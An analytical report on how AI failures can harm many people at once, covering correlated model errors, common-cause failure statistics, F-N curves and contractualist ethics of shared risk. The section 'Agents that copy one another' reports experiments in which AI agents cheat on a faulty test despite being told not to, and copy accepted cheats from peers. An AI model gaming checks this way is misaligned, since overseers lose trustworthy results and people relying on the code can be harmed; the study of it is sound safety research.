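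Models from different companies may still fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI judges that picked the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and one whose weights are public was only 0.07.

Using different models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. A majority vote among them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent, though mixtures of different models did better than repeated attempts by one. Similar style is weak evidence of similar errors. *The Hitchhiker's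 Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI assistants appear to be standardising how programmers write code, while their approaches to solving problems remain diverse.

A study published in November 2026 by the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group reached similar conclusions after interviews with 36 of Zurich's executives and 14 outside specialists. It distinguishes concentration, where many firms depend on one supplier, from correlation, where apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. This report calls the first shared exposure and the second shared error. According to Teleborsa, the study's main warning is that using different providers doesn't necessarily make the risks independent.

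Zurich commissioned the study, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, and nearly three-quarters of the interviewees worked for the company. Interviews can show what insurance professionals worry about but not how often AI systems fail together. The warning about providers is credible mainly because it matches the measurements.

Before relying on two products to back each other up, a buyer should find out whether they use the same underlying model, then ask both the same safety questions and count how often both fail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring again whenever a model changes. Errors that come from a product's own database, screen layout or local settings are more likely to affect only that product's users.

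### Agents that copy one another

AI agents that fail independently in a laboratory can start to fail together when they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct program could pass them all. Vaid told them not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read their teammates' programs and see which ones an automatic check had accepted. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

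Catching the cheats gave only partial protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated. Some agents cheated without seeing example programs. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from learning what the checker will accept.

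Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents kept quiet, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Other differences between the agents could partly explain that gap, so the experiments in which Vaid chose what each agent saw are better evidence of copying.

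Unlike the clustering in patterns B and C, copying can also raise the expected number of failures. Sixteen agents that each cheat 7% of the time will produce about one cheat, but if all sixteen see an accepted cheat and 94% copy it, they will produce about fifteen. A developer that tests its agents one at a time may therefore underestimate the risk to each person who relies on them, so even the argument from expected per-person safety needs tests on groups of agents.

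The effect varied between models. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The habit also didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A program that cheats on a test can cause harm only once someone relies on it, for instance to control a drug pump.

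A developer can test whether agents copy mistakes by having them work in a group, planting one bad example in their shared files and counting how many follow it. A mistake is more likely to stay with one agent when the agents share no files, messages or memory.

### Losing a service that many people rely on

A system can also harm people by becoming unavailable. *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI* (cash.ch) reports that three companies controlled about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024. This figure indicates shared exposure, but the damage from a fault at one provider would depend on whether the fault spread beyond one region and whether customers had a substitute.

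A government order can have the same effect as a fault. Gulf News' *The real AI risk for UAE firms may be losing access* reports that in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to restrict its model Fable 5 to American citizens, because it was concerned that users could get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. An opinion article, TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, describes organisations that lost a critical tool seemingly overnight. Both articles are warnings to businesses, and losing a tool is not in itself an injury. But they point to an advantage of controls before release, when stopping a system doesn't take away a service people already depend on.

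During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent more requests for help than its remote staff could promptly answer. Waymo says its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Many cars were disrupted at once, although they didn't all misread the junctions. A test of one car at one dark traffic light would have shown a short wait for an answer. To predict the overload, someone had to multiply the requests per car by the number of cars and compare the total with the number of staff.

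The general test is to switch a service off in a trial and see whether the substitute can serve everyone at once. A clinic that phones a pharmacist when its AI assistant fails has a good backup if other clinics' assistants still work, but not if every clinic in the city phones the same pharmacist. The loss stays mostly individual when one person's account or connection fails, or when the work can wait.

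### A checklist

1. List what the users have in common: weights, updates, training data, suppliers and emergency staff.
2. For each item, note whether the evidence shows shared exposure, shared error or simultaneous harm.
3. Put the same dangerous inputs and attacks to every version and rival product, and count how often all of them fail as well as how often each pair does.
4. Find out how many people a bad update, answer or attack could reach before anyone could stop it.
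5. Test agents in groups, with access to one another's work.
6. Switch the service off in a trial, with everyone using the backup at once.
7. Repeat the tests after each major update.

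## Working out how many people one failure could harm

If the imaginary assistant's regulator finds a fault that could harm many users at once, it still has to work out how many. The expected total is 100 deaths a year under all three patterns, but that average doesn't show how much the total in a single year can differ from it. Statisticians usually measure this spread with the variance.

### From pairs of users to a total

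Let n be the number of users, p each user's chance of dying in a year, and r the correlation between any two users' deaths. If r is 0, one user's death tells us nothing about the other's. If r is 1, either both die or neither does. The mean number of deaths is np. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean, is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

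To derive the formula, we score each user 1 if they die and 0 if they survive. Each user's score has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the total score is the sum of these n variances plus a term for each user paired with every other user. There are n(n − 1) such terms, and each equals r times p(1 − p).

*Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) uses the same step, and the fact that a variance can't be negative, to prove that r can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). Steuwer's roulette wheel over California reaches that limit. Exactly one of 40 million people dies, so the variance is zero and r is about minus one in 40 million. With the separate guns, r is zero and the variance is about 1, but the difference in r is too small to detect by studying two Californians.

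When deaths are rare, r is almost exactly the chance that a second user dies, given that the first has died. In pattern B that chance is 1 in 100, so r is about 0.01.

| Pattern | r | 1 + (n − 1)r | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 100 | 10 deaths |
| B | about 0.01 | about 1,000,000 | about 100,000,000 | about 10,000 deaths |
| C | 1 | 100,000,000 | about 10,000,000,000 | about 100,000 deaths |

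A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of total deaths by only half a percent for two users but a thousandfold for 100 million, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users. Even a correlation of one in a million matters. A user who hears of another user's death should then revise their own risk from one in a million to two in a million, which few people would notice. But across 100 million users, the standard deviation rises from 10 deaths to about 100.

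The standard deviation describes an ordinary year under pattern A, where about two-thirds of years have between 90 and 110 deaths. It doesn't describe any year under pattern B, where either nobody dies or a million people do. To find out what could happen, the regulator needs a model of the causes.

### Splitting the risk into separate and shared parts

Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A reactor's spare pumps and generators are no use as backups if one cause disables them all, an event engineers call a common-cause failure. In a common-shock model, each component can fail by itself, and an occasional shock can disable several at once. The version in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* has four inputs: the chance that a component fails by itself, the frequency of "nonlethal"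 shocks, the chance that such a shock disables any given component, and the frequency of "lethal" shocks, which disable every component.

All three patterns are special cases. Pattern A has no shocks. Pattern B has only a nonlethal shock, which occurs on average once in 10,000 years and has a 1-in-100 chance of killing each user. Pattern C has only a lethal shock. A real assistant would probably have some risk of each kind.

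The simpler beta-factor model assumes that a fixed fraction of a component's failures, called beta, come from shared causes, and that a shared cause always disables the whole group. If beta is 1% for the assistant, 99 users a year die separately on average, and each year there is also a 1-in-100-million chance that every user dies. As in pattern B, the expected number of deaths is 100, r is about 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 10,000. The mean and standard deviation therefore don't show whether a flaw might kill a million people or all 100 million.

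*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter even in small systems. Lagos and Ávila gave six shock models the same dependence between every pair of components. In networks of 30 components with strong dependence, the average number that failed at the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the shock model. The same difficulty arises in real data from the 67 language models that Chen tested on maths problems. Chen also tried a formula that allows for extra joint failures at the extremes, and set it to match how often pairs of models failed together. It predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.6% of the problems, half the actual rate.

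The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) gives less weight to the choice of model because, in two benchmark exercises, it hardly mattered when analysts used consistent data. That is reasonable for a plant with a few spare pumps, but the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission found the beta-factor model fairly accurate only for up to three or four components and too pessimistic for more. With 100 million users, the choice of model may matter more than any number the regulator puts into it.

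Common-shock models also leave out failures that spread from one component to another, which nuclear analysts model separately. Vaid's agents copied one another's cheating, so analysing them would require a model of spread as well.

### Estimating the two parts

Engineers can estimate beta by counting failures. Suppose a plant always tests two pumps together and finds one failed pump on 18 occasions and two failed pumps on one occasion. That makes 20 pump failures, of which two were shared, so beta is 2/20, or 10%.

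Few plants have enough failures to do this. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that analysts generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about how much of it is shared. The IAEA therefore recommends pooling reports from many plants and judging whether each event could have happened at the plant in question. Analysts also record near misses, such as one pump failing while the same fault was developing in another. For a rough first calculation, the agency suggests a beta of 10%, which it presumes is cautious.

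Later studies often give ranges for beta. Lagos and Ávila cite 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) uses 2% to 20% for components within one system, but 0.02% to 2% for failures across a whole plant. Nuclear software has so little failure data that *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) uses a checklist. Analysts grade eight features of the system, and beta ranges from 0.1% if every grade is the best to 30% if every grade is the worst.

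An AI developer could use these methods but not the numbers. Copies of one model are more alike than any two pumps, and beta doesn't measure how many people a shared failure would kill. It seems better to estimate separately how often the shock would occur and how many people it would affect.

Suppose the assistant's developer sends out 50 updates a year, and one update in 500,000 has a fatal flaw. The chance of a fatal update in any year is then 1 in 10,000. If half the users receive it before the developer can withdraw it, a fifth of those use the affected feature, and a tenth of those die, the update kills 1% of all users. These figures reproduce pattern B.

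The developer can measure how fast updates spread and how many people use a feature, and it may be able to estimate how often a bad answer would be fatal. But the figure of one in 500,000 is close to a guess, because nobody can examine enough updates to check it. Near misses, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, help a little. They are evidence about how often faulty updates get past the tests, but not about how often those faults would kill someone.

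### When everyone shares an unknown risk

Users' deaths can be correlated even if no single event kills more than one of them. Suppose the regulator is 99% sure that the assistant's yearly risk is 1 in 10 million per user, and 1% sure that it is about 9 in 100,000. The average is still one in a million:

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.00009 ≈ 0.000001

But the regulator shouldn't expect about 100 deaths. Either about 10 people will die in the year or about 9,000 will.

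Because the regulator doesn't know the true rate, one user's death is evidence that the rate is high. If it knew the rate, the death wouldn't change its estimate of the risk to other users. Suppose the regulator picks a user at random and learns that the user has died. The probability of the higher rate rises from 1% to about 90%, and the estimated risk to any other user rises from one in a million to about 8 in 100,000.

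The correlation produced this way equals the variance of the uncertain rate divided by p(1 − p), where p is now the average rate. This formula appears in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026). Here r is about 0.00008, and the standard deviation of the total is about 900 deaths. Lenders have the same worry about loans that default together, and *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* discusses related formulas for them.

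*Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) explains what this method assumes. If people are interchangeable and we could, in principle, keep adding similar people without limit, we can treat them as independent once we know a hidden rate. Nobody can verify that assumption, and it fails for the Californian roulette wheel, where the correlation is negative. A hidden rate can't produce a negative correlation because the rate's variance can't be negative.

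An unknown rate and a shared shock require different evidence. If the assistant's true rate is the higher one, about 25 people will die every day, and anyone counting the deaths will notice the problem quickly. The flaw in pattern B may stay hidden until the day it kills a million people. But for someone who must decide before release, both make a very bad year more likely than the average alone would indicate.

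### Drawing an F-N curve

Risk analysts often show the possible sizes of accidents on an F-N curve, where F is the expected frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Ineris, a French institute for industrial safety, uses these curves to compare routes for transporting dangerous goods. When there is a long record, analysts can draw the curve from real accidents, as the British regulator HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* does for road, rail and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. For a new technology, they have to draw it from imagined scenarios.

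TU Delft's *Risk Curve* gives an example with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 100, and the other kills 100 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. The curve shows F, the yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people. For any N from 11 to 100, only the larger accident counts, so F is 0.001. For any N from 1 to 10, both count, so F is 0.011. The area under the curve is 10 × 0.011 + 90 × 0.001, or 0.2, which is the expected number of deaths a year. Analysts usually plot both axes on logarithmic scales so that small and huge accidents fit on one graph.

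The same steps give these points for the assistant, counting each separate death in pattern A as one accident.

| Accidents killing at least | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 100 a year | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| 2 people | none | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| 1,000,000 people | none | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
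| 100,000,000 people | none | none | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The area under each curve is 100 deaths a year. Pattern A is a tall spike at the left, while B and C are low lines that run much further to the right. Some governments draw legal limits on such graphs.

The curve can also distinguish controls that look identical from one user's point of view. In pattern B, a control that makes the flaw ten times rarer lowers the whole line, while a control that makes the flaw kill a tenth as many people cuts the line off at 100,000 deaths. Both leave 10 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation falls to about 3,200 deaths with the first control and to 1,000 with the second. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which accidents arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. The variance of the total loss is the frequency of accidents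 multiplied by the average squared loss, so making losses ten times smaller reduces the variance more than making accidents ten times rarer.

To draw any of these curves, we have to decide what counts as one accident. If the assistant's wrong dose for a rare drug kills two people a week for a year, we could count that as about a hundred accidents or as one accident with about a hundred deaths. The IAEA counts failures of standby equipment together if they happen before a test could have revealed them. A similar rule for AI could group all the deaths that a fault causes before the developer has a realistic chance to stop it.

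An unknown rate needs different treatment. In the regulator's 99-to-1 case, every death is a separate accident, so the accident curve stops at N = 1, where F is either 10 or about 9,000 a year. Averaging the two, weighted by their probabilities, gives 100, as in pattern A. It would be better to draw a curve for each possibility, or to plot the total deaths in a year, which would show the 1% chance of about 9,000.

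### Why a clean record says so little

Suppose the assistant runs for ten years and nobody dies. Its developer could cite a billion user-years without a death, where a user-year is one person using the assistant for a year. If deaths were independent and the risk were one in a million per user-year, we would expect 1,000 deaths over that period, so having none would be overwhelming evidence that the risk was lower.

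Under pattern B, the same record contains only ten yearly chances for the flaw to occur. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten clean years rule out only a yearly chance above about 26%, whereas pattern B's chance is 0.01%. Adding users doesn't solve this, because the variance of the observed death rate is p(1 − p)[(1 − r)/n + r], and the final r remains however large n becomes. When r is 0.01, observing 100 million users for one year estimates the individual risk no more precisely than observing 100 independent users.

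A clean record can even mislead the regulator. One year without a death practically rules out pattern A, but it barely helps distinguish pattern B from a perfectly safe assistant, because under pattern B 9,999 years in 10,000 pass without a death. A regulator who initially thought pattern B and perfect safety equally likely would still give pattern B a probability of 49.75% after a hundred years without a death.

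When the rate is unknown, a trial with no deaths can be more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose a million people try the assistant for a year in the 99-to-1 case, where the average risk implies one death. If the risk were certainly one in a million, the chance of no deaths would be 37%. In the 99-to-1 case it is about 90%, because the rate is probably the lower one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for rates that can take many values, following a beta distribution. With the same average and correlation, the formula gives about a 95% chance of no deaths. A trial with no deaths is therefore likely, but it is still informative in the 99-to-1 case, because the higher rate would almost certainly have caused dozens of deaths.

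Records that aren't clean can mislead too. If half of the assistant's risk is separate and half is shared, about 50 people will die each year, and everyone may mistake that steady count for a measure of the whole risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that something similar may be happening with AI more widely, as incidents per use appear to be falling while the largest loss from a single incident appears to be rising. Its examples are a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022, and a 2025 lawsuit over false claims in Google's AI search that allegedly cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Two cases can't establish a trend, but a falling rate of small incidents is weak evidence that large ones are becoming rarer.

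### How far anyone can know the inputs

The tables above are exact only because the numbers are invented. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that most of the uncertainty about advanced AI comes from incomplete knowledge of the systems, because their behaviour emerges from training rather than from parts that engineers designed and understand individually. This uncertainty can shrink with research, but it doesn't average out over millions of users as independent accidents do.

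Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They point out that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against outcomes, because those catastrophes haven't happened. Incident reports are patchy, and tests mostly show whether a system has an ability, not how often its use would lead to harm. Estimates therefore depend heavily on expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody added new AI-specific safeguards. The survey presents these figures as beliefs, not measured frequencies. They also concern AI as a whole, so a regulator can't use them as the chance of a flaw in one assistant.

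Suppose the experts agree only that the assistant's flaw has a yearly chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that it would kill between 0.1% and 10% of users. One user's yearly risk could then be anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, and removing 90% of it would be worth between 9 cents and $900 a year to each user. Pattern B's figures lie in the middle of both ranges and give the earlier $9. Reporting only that number would hide the uncertainty about whether a $12 control is worth buying. A single number is enough when every plausible value leads to the same decision.

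The inputs may also be correlated. A careless developer may be more likely to release a flaw and slower to withdraw it. If there is an even chance that both inputs are at their worst, and otherwise both are at their best, the expected number of deaths is about 5,000 a year. If the regulator instead multiplies the average chance of the flaw by the average share of users killed, as if the inputs were independent, it gets about 2,550. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. Modelling the correlations is laborious, because five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45.

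They recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the controls rank in the same order under every model, the regulator can use the ranking even when the predicted losses differ widely. They also warn that a model covering only some of the ways things can go wrong may give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can justify a control if avoiding even that much risk is worth more than the control costs, but it can't show that a system is safe.

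Sometimes analysts can't justify even a rough range for how often a flaw will occur. They can still describe a scenario and its consequences, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does when it traces the steps from a system's abilities to harm in society. In a scenario for the assistant, a fatal update could reach 50 million people before the developer could withdraw it, and kill about a million of them. The regulator could use that scenario to plan hospital capacity or to ask for slower updates, but not to show that the $12 control would prevent enough expected deaths to justify its price, because that requires a probability.

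## Deciding whether it matters that many are harmed together

Suppose the regulator does have probabilities, and they indicate pattern B or C. Each user's yearly risk is still one in a million, the expected number of deaths is still 100, and the $12 control is still worth only $9 to each user. To justify the control, the regulator needs a reason to treat deaths that occur together as at least a third worse than the same number of separate deaths. Philosophers and economists have looked for such a reason, but some of their arguments count against treating deaths that occur together as worse.

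### Three ways to risk one death

In the Californian case called Wheel, a roulette ball kills exactly one person. In Guns, each gun fires independently of the others. In both cases, the government could instead cause Bob Johnson of Florida to lose a leg. Steuwer adds a case called Gas, in which a gas drifting over California has a purely random one in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing every Californian.

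Guns has the structure of pattern A and Gas has the structure of pattern C. Pattern B is somewhere between them.

Anyone who judges by each person's prospects has to treat all three cases alike. Each Californian can object to a one-in-40-million chance of death, worth 25 cents if a life is valued at $10 million, while Bob Johnson can object to the certain loss of a leg. His objection is stronger in every case, so on this view the government should put the Californians at risk. Frick reasons the same way about the vaccines, and this reasoning does not depend on how the Californians' fates are linked. Otsuka thinks it gives the wrong answer in Wheel, where somebody will certainly die so that Bob Johnson can keep his leg.

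### How judging by outcomes becomes permissive

The simplest way to judge by outcomes is to count a victim's objection in full when it is certain that there will be a victim, and otherwise to go by people's prospects. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on very unlikely events. Suppose a coin toss harms one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. The coin could also land on its edge and harm nobody, so a victim is not quite certain, and the rule goes by the two people's prospects instead. Such a remote possibility shouldn't change what we may do to them.

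Steuwer therefore builds a better version for those who judge by outcomes. We rank the Californians in each possible outcome from worst off to best off. "The worst-off Californian" then has an objection, even though different people would fill that position in different outcomes. We discount the objection according to the chance that whoever fills the position will die.

| Case | Worst-off person's chance of death | Second worst-off | Third worst-off | Expected deaths |
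|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guns | 63% | 26% | 8% | 1 |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

If we continue each row to the 40-millionth person, its chances add up to one expected death. These chances are also the heights of an F-N curve because, for example, the third worst-off person dies exactly when at least three people die.

In Wheel, the worst-off Californian has an undiscounted objection to dying, which outweighs the loss of a leg. In Guns that objection is 63% as strong, which is probably still enough. But in Gas nobody in the ranking has more than a one-in-40-million chance of death, because either everyone dies or nobody does. Bob Johnson's objection to losing a leg is therefore stronger, and the government is allowed to release the gas. This way of judging seemed too strict to allow driving, yet it allows the government to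 risk the lives of everyone in California.

Steuwer finds a conflict here between two principles that someone who judges by outcomes would want to keep. Under Ex Post Discounting, we discount each ranked person's objection by the improbability of the harm. Under Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, we treat two risks alike if they have the same expected deaths and differ only in how the deaths are spread over the possible outcomes. Gas is as hard to justify as Wheel under Equal Treatment, but much easier to justify under Ex Post Discounting.

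We could try to save both principles by multiplying each objection in Gas by the 40 million people who share it. But then we could also multiply the annoyance of the football viewers, and Jones would have to stay in the transmitter room. Perhaps a small risk of death is different in kind from annoyance, and only the risks should be added up. Steuwer replies that someone who judges by prospects could say the same and so protect the Californians in Wheel too, which would leave less reason to judge by outcomes.

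Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, recommends giving up Equal Treatment. Suppose we must either fire a revolver once at someone, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected deaths are equal, but Zameska would destroy the box, because we know there is a person in front of the gun to whom we owe a justification, whereas the box may be empty. The argument seems to give the same answer if the box might contain a hundred people. Zameska concedes that this looks implausible, but attributes it to the fact that contractualism doesn't add up objections. The argument doesn't help us compare patterns A, B and C, because the assistant's users all exist in every pattern.

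Ranking the assistant's users gives similar results to ranking the Californians. Under pattern A, about 100 users die without the $12 control and about 10 die with it, so the control takes the fiftieth worst-off user from almost certain death to almost certain survival. Under pattern B, the million worst-off users each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, and cutting that chance by 90% is worth $900 to each of them. Under pattern C, the worst-off user has the same one-in-a-million chance as everyone else, so the control fails because it is worth $9 to that user and costs $12.

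The results for A and B are less useful than they look, because a value of $900 would also justify a control that cost every user $800, or $80 billion in total, to prevent 90 expected deaths. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they face. Users face the same risk in all three patterns, so any difference between the patterns would have to come from the harm.

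Steuwer has another objection to judging by outcomes, which matters for a product that many authorities approve separately. In his example, polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical, which gives each person an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. There is a 63% chance that someone in the state dies, but only about a 1% chance that someone dies in Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 people. Judging by outcomes could therefore allow each county to use the chemical but forbid the state to use it, though every resident faces the same choice either way. Similarly, 10,000 local regulators could each approve the assistant for 10,000 users. Under pattern A, each regulator would see a 1% chance of a death in a year, so none would object, even though a hundred deaths would be expected overall.

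### Unlucky victims and doomed ones

Steuwer also judges by people's prospects, but assesses them differently from Frick. In another of Otsuka's cases, Dust, the government can release a dust cloud over California that will kill the one Californian with a particular genetic predisposition, though nobody knows who that is. Frick would say each Californian has a one-in-40-million chance of death. Steuwer says that the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die if the cloud is released, so their objection counts in full. In Wheel, by contrast, nobody is certain to die when the government decides, because the ball could still hit anyone.

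Steuwer supports the distinction with a Second World War story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. Pilots at a Pacific air base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half would have stayed behind and the other half would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return. The plan would have raised each pilot's chance of survival to one in two, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if no pilot knew which planes lacked fuel, because some of those who took off would still be doomed.

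The view requires real chance in the world as well as ignorance about it. Rüger doubts that such chances exist, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them. Frick also denies that the difference between real chance and ignorance matters morally.

If Steuwer is right, it matters a great deal what determines who is harmed by the assistant's faults. Suppose that under pattern A the hundred victims are people with an unusual combination of illnesses that the model always gets wrong. They are doomed, and their objections justify the $12 control. Suppose under pattern B the flaw would kill the 1% of users who rely on one feature. Each has a 1-in-10,000 risk, so the control is again worth $900 to each. Under pattern C there is no such group, because everyone has the same risk however we describe them. Software faults probably resemble the genetic predisposition more than the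 roulette wheel, since a fault in a finished model stays there whether or not anyone has found it.

### Hostages in glass boxes

Rüger argues against the argument from prospects with a case in which choosing the option that gives everyone the best odds means sacrificing someone. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. We must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones. Heavy glass deflects bullets, but the splinters will disfigure the people inside and permanently reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we refuse to choose, he kills everyone.

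When we can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists tell us to save Zeta. Death is a far stronger objection than disfigurement, and the 25 can't combine their objections. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage is equally likely to be in any of them. For each hostage, the expected well-being is:

- if the villain shoots at the heavy boxes, 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52
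- if he shoots at the ordinary box, 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 ≈ 9.62

When the glass is opaque, every hostage has better prospects if we let the villain shoot at the ordinary box. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, we should therefore let one person die to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury, although contractualism forbids this when the glass is clear. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should change the verdict, and regards the result as the kind of adding up of harms that contractualists set out to avoid. Steuwer can agree with Rüger about this case, because whoever is in the ordinary box would be certain to die.

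The objection is much weaker if the hostages share one fate. Suppose the villain offers to kill all 26 with a probability of 1/26 and otherwise release them unharmed, and the alternative is that he disfigures them all. The gamble is worth 9.62 to each hostage, as before, and disfigurement is worth 9.5. Nobody dies to spare someone else an injury, so it is much harder to say what would be wrong with giving every hostage the better prospect. Rüger's case therefore counts against the argument from prospects when somebody must lose, as in Wheel, but hardly at all in Gas.

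### Deciding as we would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, explain why it matters whether people share the same fate. In their example, two children will go blind unless a stranger treats them. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight, valued at 0.8 for each child on a scale where full sight is 1. The other would leave one child fully sighted and the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one with full sight.

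The risky medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each child, so the Pareto principle favours it over the safe one, which gives each child 0.8. But suppose Teresa cares enough about the worse-off child to prefer the safe medicine whenever she knows which child would get 0.65 from the risky one. She then knows that with full information she would choose the safe medicine, whether Adam or Bill stood to lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, because it would be irrational to choose the risky medicine merely because she doesn't know which child it will hurt.

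In 2009, an American task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that public officials also have duties of fairness towards the women who end up worst off, so a small gain in each woman's prospects from forgoing screening doesn't settle the question.

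Now suppose one coin toss decides how the risky medicine affects both children. Heads gives both full sight, and tails gives both 0.65. With full information, Teresa would choose the risky medicine on heads and the safe one on tails. Since she doesn't know how the coin will land, she can't use the principle to choose, and each child's prospects are again better with the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve state that their argument implies nothing about cases in which everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

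Under pattern A, the regulator is in Teresa's original position. It can be practically certain that the $12 control will save about 90 people, whoever they are. Those lives are worth $900 million and the control costs $1.2 billion, so with full information the regulator would buy the control only if it gave the victims at least a third more weight for being so much worse off than everyone else. Under patterns B and C, full information would usually reveal that there was no flaw that year and the control wasted money. The regulator can't tell in advance what it would choose with full information, so the argument doesn't apply.

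### When everyone's outcome is equal

*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) develops a method that covers all of these cases. It starts by requiring that when two gambles would each leave everyone equally well off in every possible outcome, we should prefer the one with the higher expected value for each person. The method therefore treats a group whose members always end up equally well off like a single person taking a risk.

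When outcomes are unequal, the method finds the level of well-being which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. It then takes the expected value of that level over the possible outcomes. For people with well-being u₁ to uₙ, the level is

e = φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n]

where φ is a function that rises more and more slowly, so that losses to people who are badly off matter more. If φ is the square root, e is the square of the average square root.

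In a two-person example, life scores 1 and death scores 0. If both live, e is 1. If one dies, e is the square of one half, or 0.25, so the loss is 0.75. If both die, the loss is 1. Three risks with one expected death each can therefore have different expected losses.

| Risk to two people | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| One of them, we don't know which, is certain to die | 0.75 |
| Each has a separate 1-in-2 chance of dying | ½ × 0.75 + ¼ × 1 = 0.625 |
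| There is a 1-in-2 chance that both die | ½ × 1 = 0.5 |

The order is the same for any φ that rises more and more slowly, so Fleurbaey would reduce the risk in Wheel first, then in Guns, and then in Gas. Some readers will find it hard to accept that a risk of killing everybody is the most tolerable of the three. Fleurbaey thinks this reaction is attractive only while we worry that a catastrophe would endanger later generations, and that the calculation should already include those generations if they are at risk.

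With the square root, the $12 control is worth about $18 to each user under pattern A. If a small share x of the users die, the loss is 1 − (1 − x)², which is almost 2x, so each death counts about double. Under pattern B, the value is about $17.90, because 1% of the users is still a small share. Under pattern C, either everyone dies or nobody does, so each death counts once and the value falls to $9. Fleurbaey's method can therefore justify the $12 control under pattern B, but only because the victims do much worse than the survivors. It gives no extra weight to a million people dying together.

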